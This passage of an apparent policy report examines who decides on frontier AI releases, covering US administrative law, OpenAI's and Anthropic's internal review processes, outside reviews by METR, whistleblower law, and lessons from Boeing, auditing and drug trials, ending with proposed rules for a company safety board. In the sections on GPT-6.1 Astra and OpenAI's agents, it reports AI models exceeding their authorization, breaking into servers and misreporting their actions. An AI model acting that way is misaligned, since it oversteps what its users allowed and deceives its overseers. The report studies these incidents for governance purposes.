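*Slaughter* could affect these judges in two opposite ways. The President can now probably fire the SEC's commissioners and the members of the Merit Systems Protection Board at will, which would leave the judges with only one layer of protection, and one layer is easier to defend. But a President could also argue that the judges themselves use executive power and that no law may restrict their removal. The majority did not settle that question. Even if the good-cause rule survives, its value will depend partly on whether board members are willing to rule against a President who can fire them at will.

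### Penalties and the right to a jury

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court moved some cases from the agency's in-house judges to federal court. The SEC had ordered Jarkesy and his firm to pay a $300,000 penalty for securities fraud. The Court held, 6 to 3, that he had a right to a jury trial because the claim resembled an ordinary fraud case and the penalty was meant to punish. It did not rule on the in-house judges' protection from being fired.

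A year later, two former SEC lawyers, Morgan and Zaccaro (2025), treated it as news in *Staff Gone Rogue* that an SEC judge was presiding over a contested case at all. A federal judge has life tenure and does not work for the prosecutors, so a defendant in court does not need the protection of section 554(d).

*Jarkesy* would probably not help a developer whose model the government refused to license, because a refusal is not a fine and the ruling does not require a jury for ordinary licensing. Its effect on export fines is less certain. A company might demand a jury in place of BIS's formal hearing, and the government would answer that Congress has long let officials impose foreign trade penalties without one.

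### Testing, recommending and deciding at the Commerce Department

CAISI tests frontier models and BIS can restrict them, but the Commerce Secretary, who signed the letter to Anthropic, oversees both units. Kessler relied on this apparent separation between gathering evidence and acting on it when he told Congress that analyzing Fable 5 was CAISI's function.

Section 554(d) would not require more than this, because the export-control exemption covers "is informed" letters. Even without that exemption, the section would not bind the Secretary as head of the department.

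Whether the division works depends largely on who recommends what to do. If CAISI's testers send BIS a written report and someone else makes the recommendation, the developer could in principle dispute the report. If the testers also meet privately with the Secretary and urge a ban, they are both providing evidence and advising on the decision. The public record does not show which of these happened in June 2026, or whether CAISI made a recommendation at all.

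Testers can be biased toward a developer as well as against it. CAISI depends on companies' cooperation for early access to their models. An engineer who spent six weeks helping a company repair its safeguards may be reluctant to report that the repair failed. One who discovered a flaw may overrate its importance. In either case, it would help to have another expert examine the results before an official relies on them.

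The patent board's experience also suggests that a manager or political appointee could change CAISI's conclusions before they reached BIS, and the developer would see only the final version, if any. Keeping the original report and the name of anyone who changed it would make such changes much easier to detect. A later reviewer could see whether the Secretary had overruled the testers or asked them to write something different. The Secretary would still be free to reject CAISI's advice.

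Full separation would bar the people who tested the model from advising the Secretary. That could leave the Secretary with worse advice, because the government may have only a handful of people who can judge a particular attack, and in an emergency there may be no time to find others. Under the APA, investigators can still speak as witnesses with the other side present. CAISI's testers could do the same by answering the Secretary's questions on a call that includes the developer's engineers.

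## Safety decisions inside AI companies

The Administrative Procedure Act does not apply when an AI company decides whether to release its own model. The people who test the model, sell it and approve its release all work for the same business. Most of the limits on them come from the company's own policies, a few state laws and, in OpenAI's case, promises it made to two attorneys general in 2025.

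### OpenAI's path to a release

OpenAI describes its process in two documents. The *Preparedness Framework* is its own policy on severe risks, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California and European Union rules. OpenAI was preparing a new version of the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It was still using the framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach its "Critical" level for hacking ability.

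Before releasing a model, OpenAI's staff measure whether it could contribute to severe harm, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. To decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, OpenAI uses both the test scores and a "holistic judgment" that considers, among other things, how reliable the tests were. Considering reliability is sensible because tests can be wrong, but it also lets someone argue privately that a bad result was a fluke.

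The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, then reviews the evidence. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two reports the group receives, one on the model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. The group may hear from outside experts, but OpenAI does not promise to consult any for a particular release.

The group only makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks makes the final decision. OpenAI says it records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning out of date.

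The last check is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI (2025) told governments that the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. According to the Delaware attorney general's October 2025 statement on OpenAI's restructuring, the committee can also stop a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. But OpenAI describes the committee's role as oversight, so a release can apparently go ahead unless the committee intervenes.

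It is unclear how independent the first step is. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. But OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### The undertakings to the attorneys general

When OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, California and Delaware secured 20 concessions. One requires that, when deciding on safety and security, the new company's directors consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has pressed the two states to police the restructuring, considers this concession the most important.

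Suppose the Safety Advisory Group recommends delaying a model for a month because it exceeded its instructions in 3 percent of test tasks. The head of sales tells the chief executive over lunch that a large customer will sign with a competitor unless the model comes out on Friday. An investor calls that evening to say the same thing. The chief executive rejects the recommendation, with the written justification that better monitoring will catch most of the errors.

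If the directors had approved that release to keep the customer, they would have broken the promise to the states. But neither conversation has to appear in the justification, so an attorney general who read it would see only an argument about monitoring. The promise binds directors, and it is less clear how it applies to a chief executive who decides as a manager, even one who sits on the board.

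OpenAI can also change its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Its lawyers oversee updates, and important changes go to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI then has 30 days to publish the change and the reasons for it. It could loosen a threshold, release a model the next day, and not tell the public about the change for another four weeks.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, proposes a stricter process for training, in which the largest runs would need structured safety documents before they continue. Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the documents, and each could veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). Someone privately pressing for a run to go ahead would therefore have to persuade every manager, while someone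 trying to stop it would need only one. OpenAI has begun to apply the guidelines, but they cover training and not release.

### Anthropic's path to a release

Anthropic's main policy is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8. Two people have had the central role under it: the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company, took that job in October 2024. Under the 2025 version, the two decided whether to release a model after reading a report on its capabilities. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision, the report and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they did not need approval from either.

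Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The company had pledged to stop training a model that passed a danger threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic replaced this pledge with more flexible responses, partly because an executive thought it made little sense to stop while competitors continued.

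Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which explain why it decided to continue developing or releasing its models. They go beyond the usual safety document for a new model by estimating both the overall risk and the marginal risk, which is the extra risk Anthropic's models add to the risk from other companies' models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the board and the Trust must approve such a decision if it relies partly on marginal risk.

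This is a useful check because "our competitors are doing it anyway" is one of the easiest arguments to make in private, and more people have to agree if Anthropic relies on it. But an executive persuaded by that argument could still justify the release on other grounds, such as strong safeguards, and avoid the extra vote.

The Trust is a separate body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust became a majority of the board when the drug company executive Vas Narasimhan joined. In October 2026, Fortune reported on the share structure described in Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Under that structure, the Trust elects most of the directors, while the seven founders control 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else through a single share. The Trust has no end date,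 but its power can be changed by amendment.

Ordinary shareholders will have little formal power over a release, so someone who wants to influence it has more reason to talk to the founders, directors or trustees. Amazon, as an investor and supplier, presumably has regular access to Anthropic's executives.

Neither company appears to have published a rule on private contact with the people who make these decisions. The table shows who could easily reach them and what record they leave.

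| Step | Who could speak to them privately | What the company writes down | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: testing | Colleagues, managers, product teams | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Main findings, at release |
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Product heads, executives, invited experts | Recommendation and reasons | Little about disagreements |
| OpenAI: chief executive | Staff, investors, customers, competitors, officials | Justification for accepting the risk | A published summary; EU regulators receive a fuller report |
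| OpenAI: board committee | Executives, employees, investors | Probably minutes | Normally nothing |
| Anthropic: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff, investors, customers, competitors, officials | Risk Report | Redacted report; some outside reviewers see more |
| Anthropic: board and Trust | Executives, founders, investors | Probably minutes and any approval | Normally not the discussion |

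Google DeepMind relies more on its own managers. Under its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils judge whether the safety case for a dangerous model is good enough. DeepMind has no equivalent of Anthropic's Trust, and no attorney general has required its parent company's directors to put safety ahead of profit. An outside party trying to influence a release would have fewer independent people to persuade.

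### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve important releases. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval.

The evidence for this is good because Microsoft eventually confirmed it. In a June 2024 New York Times article, Kevin Roose reported the claim by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. A Microsoft spokesperson first denied that the test had used GPT-4 but, after looking into it further, said that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

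*The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, a 2025 Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey, describes how OpenAI's directors learned of the missed review. An employee told one of them about it in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting where neither Altman, the chief executive, nor Greg Brockman, the president, had mentioned it. On another occasion, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three disputed features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the documents and found approval for only one.

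A ban on private contact with directors would have made this worse. The employee's remark in the hallway was a private communication about a safety decision, and the board learned from it something that management had left out. Toner could then check what Altman had said about the three features against the written approvals. Directors need both private warnings from staff and documents to compare with the chief executive's account.

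*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes the India test as one of the red flags that led the board to briefly fire Altman in November 2023. But WilmerHale, a law firm OpenAI hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust caused the firing, not concerns about product safety. Both could be true, since directors who think a chief executive has misled them about a safety review may stop trusting him about other things. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, so outsiders cannot see how WilmerHale treated the India test.

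### GPT-4 Turbo

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, was about whether the joint board had to review it at all. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the dispute, testified under oath that Altman had falsely told her the company's legal department had decided the model did not need the review, according to AInauten's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. The jury heard her testimony in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Hagey had earlier reported that Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman this.

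Murati's testimony is better evidence than an anonymous account, because she spoke under oath about a conversation she took part in. But she had fallen out with Altman. In the same testimony, she said he was "creating chaos" and telling different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Altman might have misunderstood the lawyer, or the lawyer might have forgotten a conversation. A short written opinion from the legal department would have settled the question.

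Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made the stronger claim that Altman released the model without a safety review. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo asked Schizer, an expert on nonprofit boards, to assume this was true, and Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct. His answer helps explain what a board should do, but it is not evidence for Molo's claim. Murati's testimony about Altman's statement does not prove the claim either, since she could have sent the model for review after learning that the statement was wrong.

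Altman allegedly told his colleague Murati that the rules did not require a review. Unlike a competitor calling a federal official, he did not need to argue that the model was safe. His statement could have kept that question from ever reaching the people whose job was to answer it. Because he was speaking to Murati, the statement would not have appeared in a log of contacts with the joint board, but it would have appeared in a written record of every decision to skip a review.

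### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety test results. It had intended to build the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. On September 28, the day before its developer conference, the company confirmed a Wall Street Journal report of the decision.

Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what it had done. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* cites the Journal's report that tests had also found more deception than in the previous model, including cases in which Astra did not accurately disclose its actions. But Jain said Astra was less lazy than its predecessor, and Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, notes that OpenAI had called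 it "state-of-the-art" at software engineering and several other tasks.

AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns that the company's researchers raised. This is evidence that OpenAI's safety staff can stop a valuable product. However, OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for the delay by then. Its agents had broken into another company's servers in July, and one of its models had accessed an Australian health database. A new model that exceeded its authorization could have been expensive for OpenAI as well as dangerous for its users.

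Jain publicly gave the reasons for the decision, but the press accounts do not report who made it, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, or whether anyone argued for releasing the model anyway. If the group unanimously opposed the release, the case shows only that management listened. It is better evidence that the process can withstand pressure if the group was divided and a safety manager won the argument against the sales staff.

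Outsiders are also more likely to hear about a canceled launch than about a safety objection that management overruled. One good decision is therefore weak evidence of how often OpenAI's management follows its safety staff's advice.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Soon afterwards, a dispute broke out over what OpenAI's safety researchers may tell people outside the company. On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three of them, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization.

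The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter a week later. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate the July break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers wrote in the letter that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

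OpenAI said its investigation found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what they had shared.

Nobody outside OpenAI can judge these accounts without seeing the messages. A company has a legitimate interest in stopping employees from sending secrets to outsiders, even outsiders it has invited in. Employees can also have good reasons to break a confidentiality rule. But OpenAI wrote the rule and decided who had broken it, and the case concerned contact with a group that was investigating OpenAI.

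OpenAI's fired safety researchers sent a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory body, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that the way OpenAI had talked about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, the committee may now hear less from employees like the one who stopped an OpenAI director in the hallway in 2022, while executives and investors have no comparable reason to keep quiet.

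### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR has also reviewed two of Anthropic's claims with access to evidence the public could not see. On October 20, 2026, it published a review of Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

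After reading examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version could therefore have overestimated the safeguards.

The second review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, came out on November 5. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also said that the company's August Risk Report had understated the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

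That may be a good reason to keep the details secret, but readers then have to trust METR's account of them. The account is still useful because METR saw both versions and could say which way the missing evidence pointed. Five days after the second review, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It is unclear whether METR's work affected the decision.

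These two reviews tested Anthropic's evidence and reasoning, but did not investigate who had lobbied the decision-makers. METR could find that a report overstated how good the safeguards were without knowing whether an executive had asked for that. METR also depends on Anthropic for access, so if Anthropic dislikes a review, it can make the next one harder.

OpenAI began a similar arrangement in November. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, said that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover conversations with employees, disputes and publication. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than that.

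### California's and New York's laws

The laws described here require AI companies to publish their safety policies and report accidents, and in some cases let outsiders see what a board discussed. None of them requires a company to log private contacts with the people who decide on a release.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

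A company's duty to follow its framework gives some legal force to the promises in it. OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, includes a promise to write a justification for accepting a model's risks. If OpenAI released a model without writing one, California could argue that it had broken the law. But the document refers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides, and it is uncertain whether the state could enforce those details too.

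A company can meet this duty with a justification that doesn't mention a call from an investor. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban might apply if a company described a release as safe when its own tests showed otherwise, but it would be much harder to apply if the company gave a true safety reason and didn't disclose a commercial one.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. They must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years, so investigators may be able to find it. Incident reports sent to the state are exempt from California's public records law.

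New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's law and is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies. Faster reporting will help after an incident, but it will not show who argued for the release.

### Directors and shareholders in Delaware

OpenAI's and Anthropic's main companies are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines the duties their directors owe them. Under *Caremark*, a 1996 case, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, and must not ignore the warnings it produces.

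*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose after contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no committee or regular procedure for discussing food safety, and its minutes did not show that the reports had reached it. The Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit against the directors go ahead because food safety was essential to a company that sold only ice cream.

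A court would probably consider model safety just as important to a frontier AI company. This gives directors a good reason to ask for safety reports and record that they discussed them. But shareholders rarely win *Caremark* cases, because they must show bad faith, not just poor judgment. Directors who read every test result and then approved a release because an investor pressed them might have met their *Caremark* duty. At OpenAI, though, they would have broken the promise to consider only the mission.

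Shareholders can also ask to inspect a company's records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. They need a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025, so shareholders now usually get board minutes and the documents directors received, but not emails or text messages. A court can order more if the shareholder shows a compelling need. A call to the chief executive would appear in these records only if someone mentioned it to the board.

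OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation, so an investor in the business probably cannot use section 220 to see the foundation's minutes. The attorneys general have a better chance of getting them because they supervise charities.

### Protection for employees who report a danger

SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate.

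Outside evaluators and journalists are not on that list. If Korbak had sent METR information about a dangerous model, the Act would probably not have protected the message, even though OpenAI had hired METR to investigate. The Act might have protected the same message to the attorney general. There is no public evidence that any of the three researchers made such a report, and OpenAI denies that it fired them for raising concerns.

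Large developers must also give employees a way to report dangers anonymously. They must update the employee every month on the company's response to the report, and inform their officers and directors of reports at least every quarter. An engineer who thinks a model is unsafe can therefore warn the board anonymously. The law does not require any record if a sales manager asks the chief executive to release the model despite the warning.

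## Protecting reviewers who work for the company they judge

California's SB 53 protects AI company employees who report a danger, but people who review a model before release also need protection from colleagues who want a particular answer. Aviation, auditing and drug testing have dealt with this problem for decades, because companies in all three fields pay the people who judge their work.

### Boeing employees who certify Boeing aircraft

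The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work. These employees, now called unit members, approve designs, inspect parts and witness tests for the agency. They must act independently of their employer while they do this, but the employer still sets their pay.

Boeing had about 1,500 such reviewers in 2019, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 staff, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Under an older system, reviewers dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. The current system, fully in place since 2009, lets Boeing appoint its own reviewers and puts its managers between them and the agency. The change saved the FAA time but made it harder for a worried engineer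 to talk to the regulator.

In November 2016, a few months before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed its reviewers, and more than 520 answered. Thirty-nine percent reported undue pressure, most of them in more than one situation, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee's report describes the 39 percent inconsistently, in one place as believing they had experienced undue pressure and in another as having perceived "potential" pressure. Boeing's chief executive pointed out to Congress that 97 percent of those surveyed understood the process for reporting pressure, but they could still have been afraid to use it.

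### What Boeing's reviewers did not tell the FAA

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

Boeing's reviewers knew about several warning signs. In 2013, one of them approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because Boeing feared that calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. Early in the 737 MAX program, a Boeing test pilot also took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Several reviewers knew about that test but didn't tell the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to.

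The committee did not show that anyone threatened Boeing's reviewers. Some of them seem to have taken a narrow view of their job, and colleagues talked others out of their concerns. A ban on threats would therefore not have been enough. The reviewers also needed a duty to pass on bad results and a direct way to do it.

The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that the structure of Boeing's review unit did not ensure its members' independence. The Columbian reported that the audit documented cases in which Boeing managers pushed for a finding of compliance "without sufficient time to perform a review". The FAA's own staff had a similar problem. NPR's *Watchdog Faults FAA For ‘Significant Misunderstanding’ Of Flight System* (2021) reported that some of them told the auditors that FAA managers had seemed to agree with them in internal meetings, then decided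 in Boeing's favor after talking to the company.

### The 2020 ban on interference

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Justia's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020) reproduces part of the section that protects reviewers. The section requires the FAA to keep trying to eliminate or minimize interference, and makes interference by a company's supervisors unlawful. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the ban covers makers of large passenger and cargo aircraft, and the FAA can fine a supervisor for each violation. Reviewers must promptly report any interference.

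The Act's definition of interference, as published by FindLaw, covers "blatant or egregious" behavior, such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would think was meant to improperly influence a reviewer. It also covers giving a reviewer other duties that conflict with the review.

The word "blatant" leaves a large gap in the law. A supervisor who shouts at a reviewer has probably broken it, but one who controls the reviewer's next raise and says pleasantly that the whole team is counting on a Friday delivery probably has not. The ban covers supervisors but not colleagues of equal rank, although a separate FAA regulation requires the company to prevent any interference with its reviewers' work.

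### Evidence since the ban

An expert panel that Congress required in the same Act spent a year examining Boeing and interviewed more than 250 people. It published 27 findings in February 2024, in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. By then, Boeing had moved the reviewers' unit away from the design engineers and appointed an ombudsperson to help the reviewers. The panel thought these changes had reduced opportunities for retaliation.

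But Boeing could still punish reviewers through their pay and their place on the furlough list. Some engineers were formally assigned a new supervisor but still reported to the old one. Supervisors who controlled a reviewer's salary also took part in the annual audit of that reviewer's work. Some reviewers said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they had not asked for.

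Boeing gave the panel no figures on whether its changes were working, so the panel's report doesn't show whether undue pressure has become less common since 2016. The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

A month later, DOT OIG's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) criticized the FAA for not making Boeing provide enough detail about allegations of undue pressure and for becoming slower to resolve them. FAA managers had also started a request to give Boeing's unit more authority without knowing that investigations into undue pressure were under way.

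In September 2025, the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing. According to FAA (2025), a Boeing employee outside the review unit pressed a reviewer to approve a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, even though the reviewer had found that the plane did not meet the standards. The proposed fines also cover hundreds of quality violations, and the total is far less than the price of one airliner. Still, the case shows that the FAA can discover and act on a single instance of pressure, which it could hardly have done without knowing whose judgment the law protected.

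### Coercing or misleading an auditor

A public company hires an outside accounting firm to check its financial statements. Section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, protects that check. The SEC's rule under section 303 has four main elements:

- The person is an officer or director of the company, or acts under the direction of one.
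- The person coerces, manipulates, misleads or fraudulently influences the auditor.
- The auditor is examining or reviewing financial statements that the company must file.
- The person knew or should have known that success could make those statements materially misleading.

This rule is broader than the aviation ban because it covers lies as well as threats, but under both, the government does not have to prove that the pressure worked. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2003, it gave examples of improper pressure, including offering an auditor a future job, threatening to cancel the audit firm's contract, and trying to have a partner removed from the audit because the partner objected to the company's accounting.

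Only the SEC can bring a civil case under section 303. It has mostly used the rule against executives who lied to auditors, usually as one charge in a larger fraud case. In 2019, it accused three former executives of MiMedx, a company that sells human tissue products, of recording revenue too early and misleading the auditors about it. A jury convicted two of them on related criminal charges the next year. Cases based only on threats are much rarer. The rule may deter threats, or auditors who give in to them may seldom report them. Lies are also easier to prove, because there is often a false document.

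Section 303 works alongside other protections. A committee of independent directors must hire, pay and oversee the auditor, so the finance chief cannot fire a firm for being difficult. A public company that changes auditors must announce it within four business days and disclose any recent serious disagreements. The former auditor then states in a public letter whether it agrees with the company's account. Boeing's reviewers have nothing like these protections, and they are also more vulnerable than an accounting firm, which has other clients.

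### Closed sessions in drug trials

In a large drug trial, patients and their doctors usually don't know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. Somebody still has to watch for harm during the trial, so the sponsor, usually the company that makes the drug, often appoints a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians.

The committee typically meets in two sessions. In the open session, the sponsor's staff can discuss recruitment, missing data and the total number of heart attacks or deaths, without a breakdown by treatment. They leave before the closed session, where the committee and a statistician independent of the sponsor look at unblinded results, which show what happened to each treatment group. Afterwards the sponsor normally hears only a recommendation, such as to continue or stop the trial. The minutes of the closed session stay confidential until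 the trial ends.

The sponsor chooses and pays the committee, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not generally require one except in some emergency research. The main protection is that the sponsor does not know how the drug is doing, so its marketing director cannot lobby the committee to overlook bad results.

A trial of the weight-loss drug Contrave shows what can happen when interim results become public. Before approving the drug, the FDA needed early evidence that it did not harm the heart, so some people at the manufacturer, Orexigen, had permission to see interim results from about 8,900 patients. In March 2015 Orexigen published them in a securities filing about a new patent. The results looked very good, with 35 heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths among patients on the drug and 59 among those on placebo.

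The benefit did not last. The trial's leaders later reported in the medical journal *JAMA* that by the halfway point there had been 90 events on the drug and 102 on placebo. Subtracting the earlier figures leaves 55 new events on the drug and 43 on placebo, so the drug group did worse in the second period. The trial's leaders ended it early, partly because patients and doctors who had read the good news might behave differently. The breach therefore left doctors without a reliable answer about the drug's effect on the heart. It happened through an authorized exception to the secrecy rules, not a leak by the committee.

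### Which protections mattered

| Field | Protected reviewers | What the company may not do | Whom the reviewers answer to | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Unit members | Supervisors may not interfere | A separate unit inside Boeing, and the FAA | FAA, mainly with fines |
| Auditing | The outside auditor | Officers and directors may not coerce or mislead | Independent directors | SEC, with fines and bans on running public companies |
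| Drug trials | Members of the monitoring committee | The sponsor's staff may not join closed sessions | The committee advises the sponsor or the trial's leaders | FDA, which can refuse to rely on the trial |

These fields differ in too many ways to show exactly how much each protection contributes. The evidence is strongest for a reporting line outside management, because the weaknesses the FAA panel found at Boeing mostly involved supervisors who still controlled reviewers' careers. The ban on pressure seems to need a broad definition, because the aviation ban would not have covered much of the silence about MCAS. A rule like the SEC's, which bans misleading a reviewer, might have covered some of it.

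A defined list of reviewers makes a ban enforceable but leaves other people out. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, warned its general manager in 2018 that exhausted staff were making the planes unsafe, and suggested halting production. He later wrote to the chief executive and twice to the whole board, which never replied. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the problems he described caused either crash. Pierson was not one of the FAA's reviewers, so a law that protects only them would not have helped him. A company also needs a separate channel for warnings from everyone else.

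A regulator can punish only the violations it learns about. The FAA had the power to punish in 2024 but did not insist on detailed reports.

### Model rules for a company safety board

An AI company could combine these protections in a short set of rules for its safety board, the internal group that reviews a model and recommends whether to release it. In the rules below, "decision-makers" include the board's members, the staff who advise them, and the executive who accepts or rejects the board's recommendation.

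1. The company's independent directors keep a list of decision-makers, which every employee can read.
2. A decision is pending once the company sets a target release date or starts final safety tests, whichever comes first. From then on, a decision-maker who hears an argument about the release outside a recorded meeting logs it within one business day, and always before the decision. The entry names the speaker and gives the outcome the speaker wanted, the reasons and any new facts. Questions about timing do not count.
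3. Nobody may threaten, reward or mislead a member of the safety board, or withhold a relevant test result from it.
4. People who built the model or will sell it can present evidence to the board in an open session. They leave before the board discusses its recommendation.
5. An executive who rejects the recommendation signs written reasons that answer the board's concerns. The board can attach a reply. The independent directors receive both at least 48 hours before the release. An order to delay or withdraw a model takes effect immediately.
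6. Until a year after the decision, only the independent directors can dismiss, demote or reassign a member of the safety board or cut the member's pay. If a member leaves, the company gives the outside reader its explanation and the member's own account within four business days.
7. The independent directors appoint an outside reader for a fixed term. This person reads the full log, interviews decision-makers, and publishes the number of contacts, late entries and overrides each year. The reader can report a suspected violation to the state attorney general.

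Under the second rule, the log starts early because much of the lobbying may happen before a formal review opens. The fourth rule keeps developers out of only the final discussion. They can still see test results, unlike in a drug trial, because engineers need the results to fix the model. They can also give evidence openly, as investigators can in a federal hearing.

The sixth rule would change who judges an accusation of leaking secrets, which matters in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissed researchers. It would not protect someone who really had leaked them.

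These rules would be only company policy unless someone outside the company could enforce them. Under SB 53, California could seek a penalty if a large developer put the rules in its published safety framework and then broke them, although the company could still rewrite the framework later.

### The rules applied to one release

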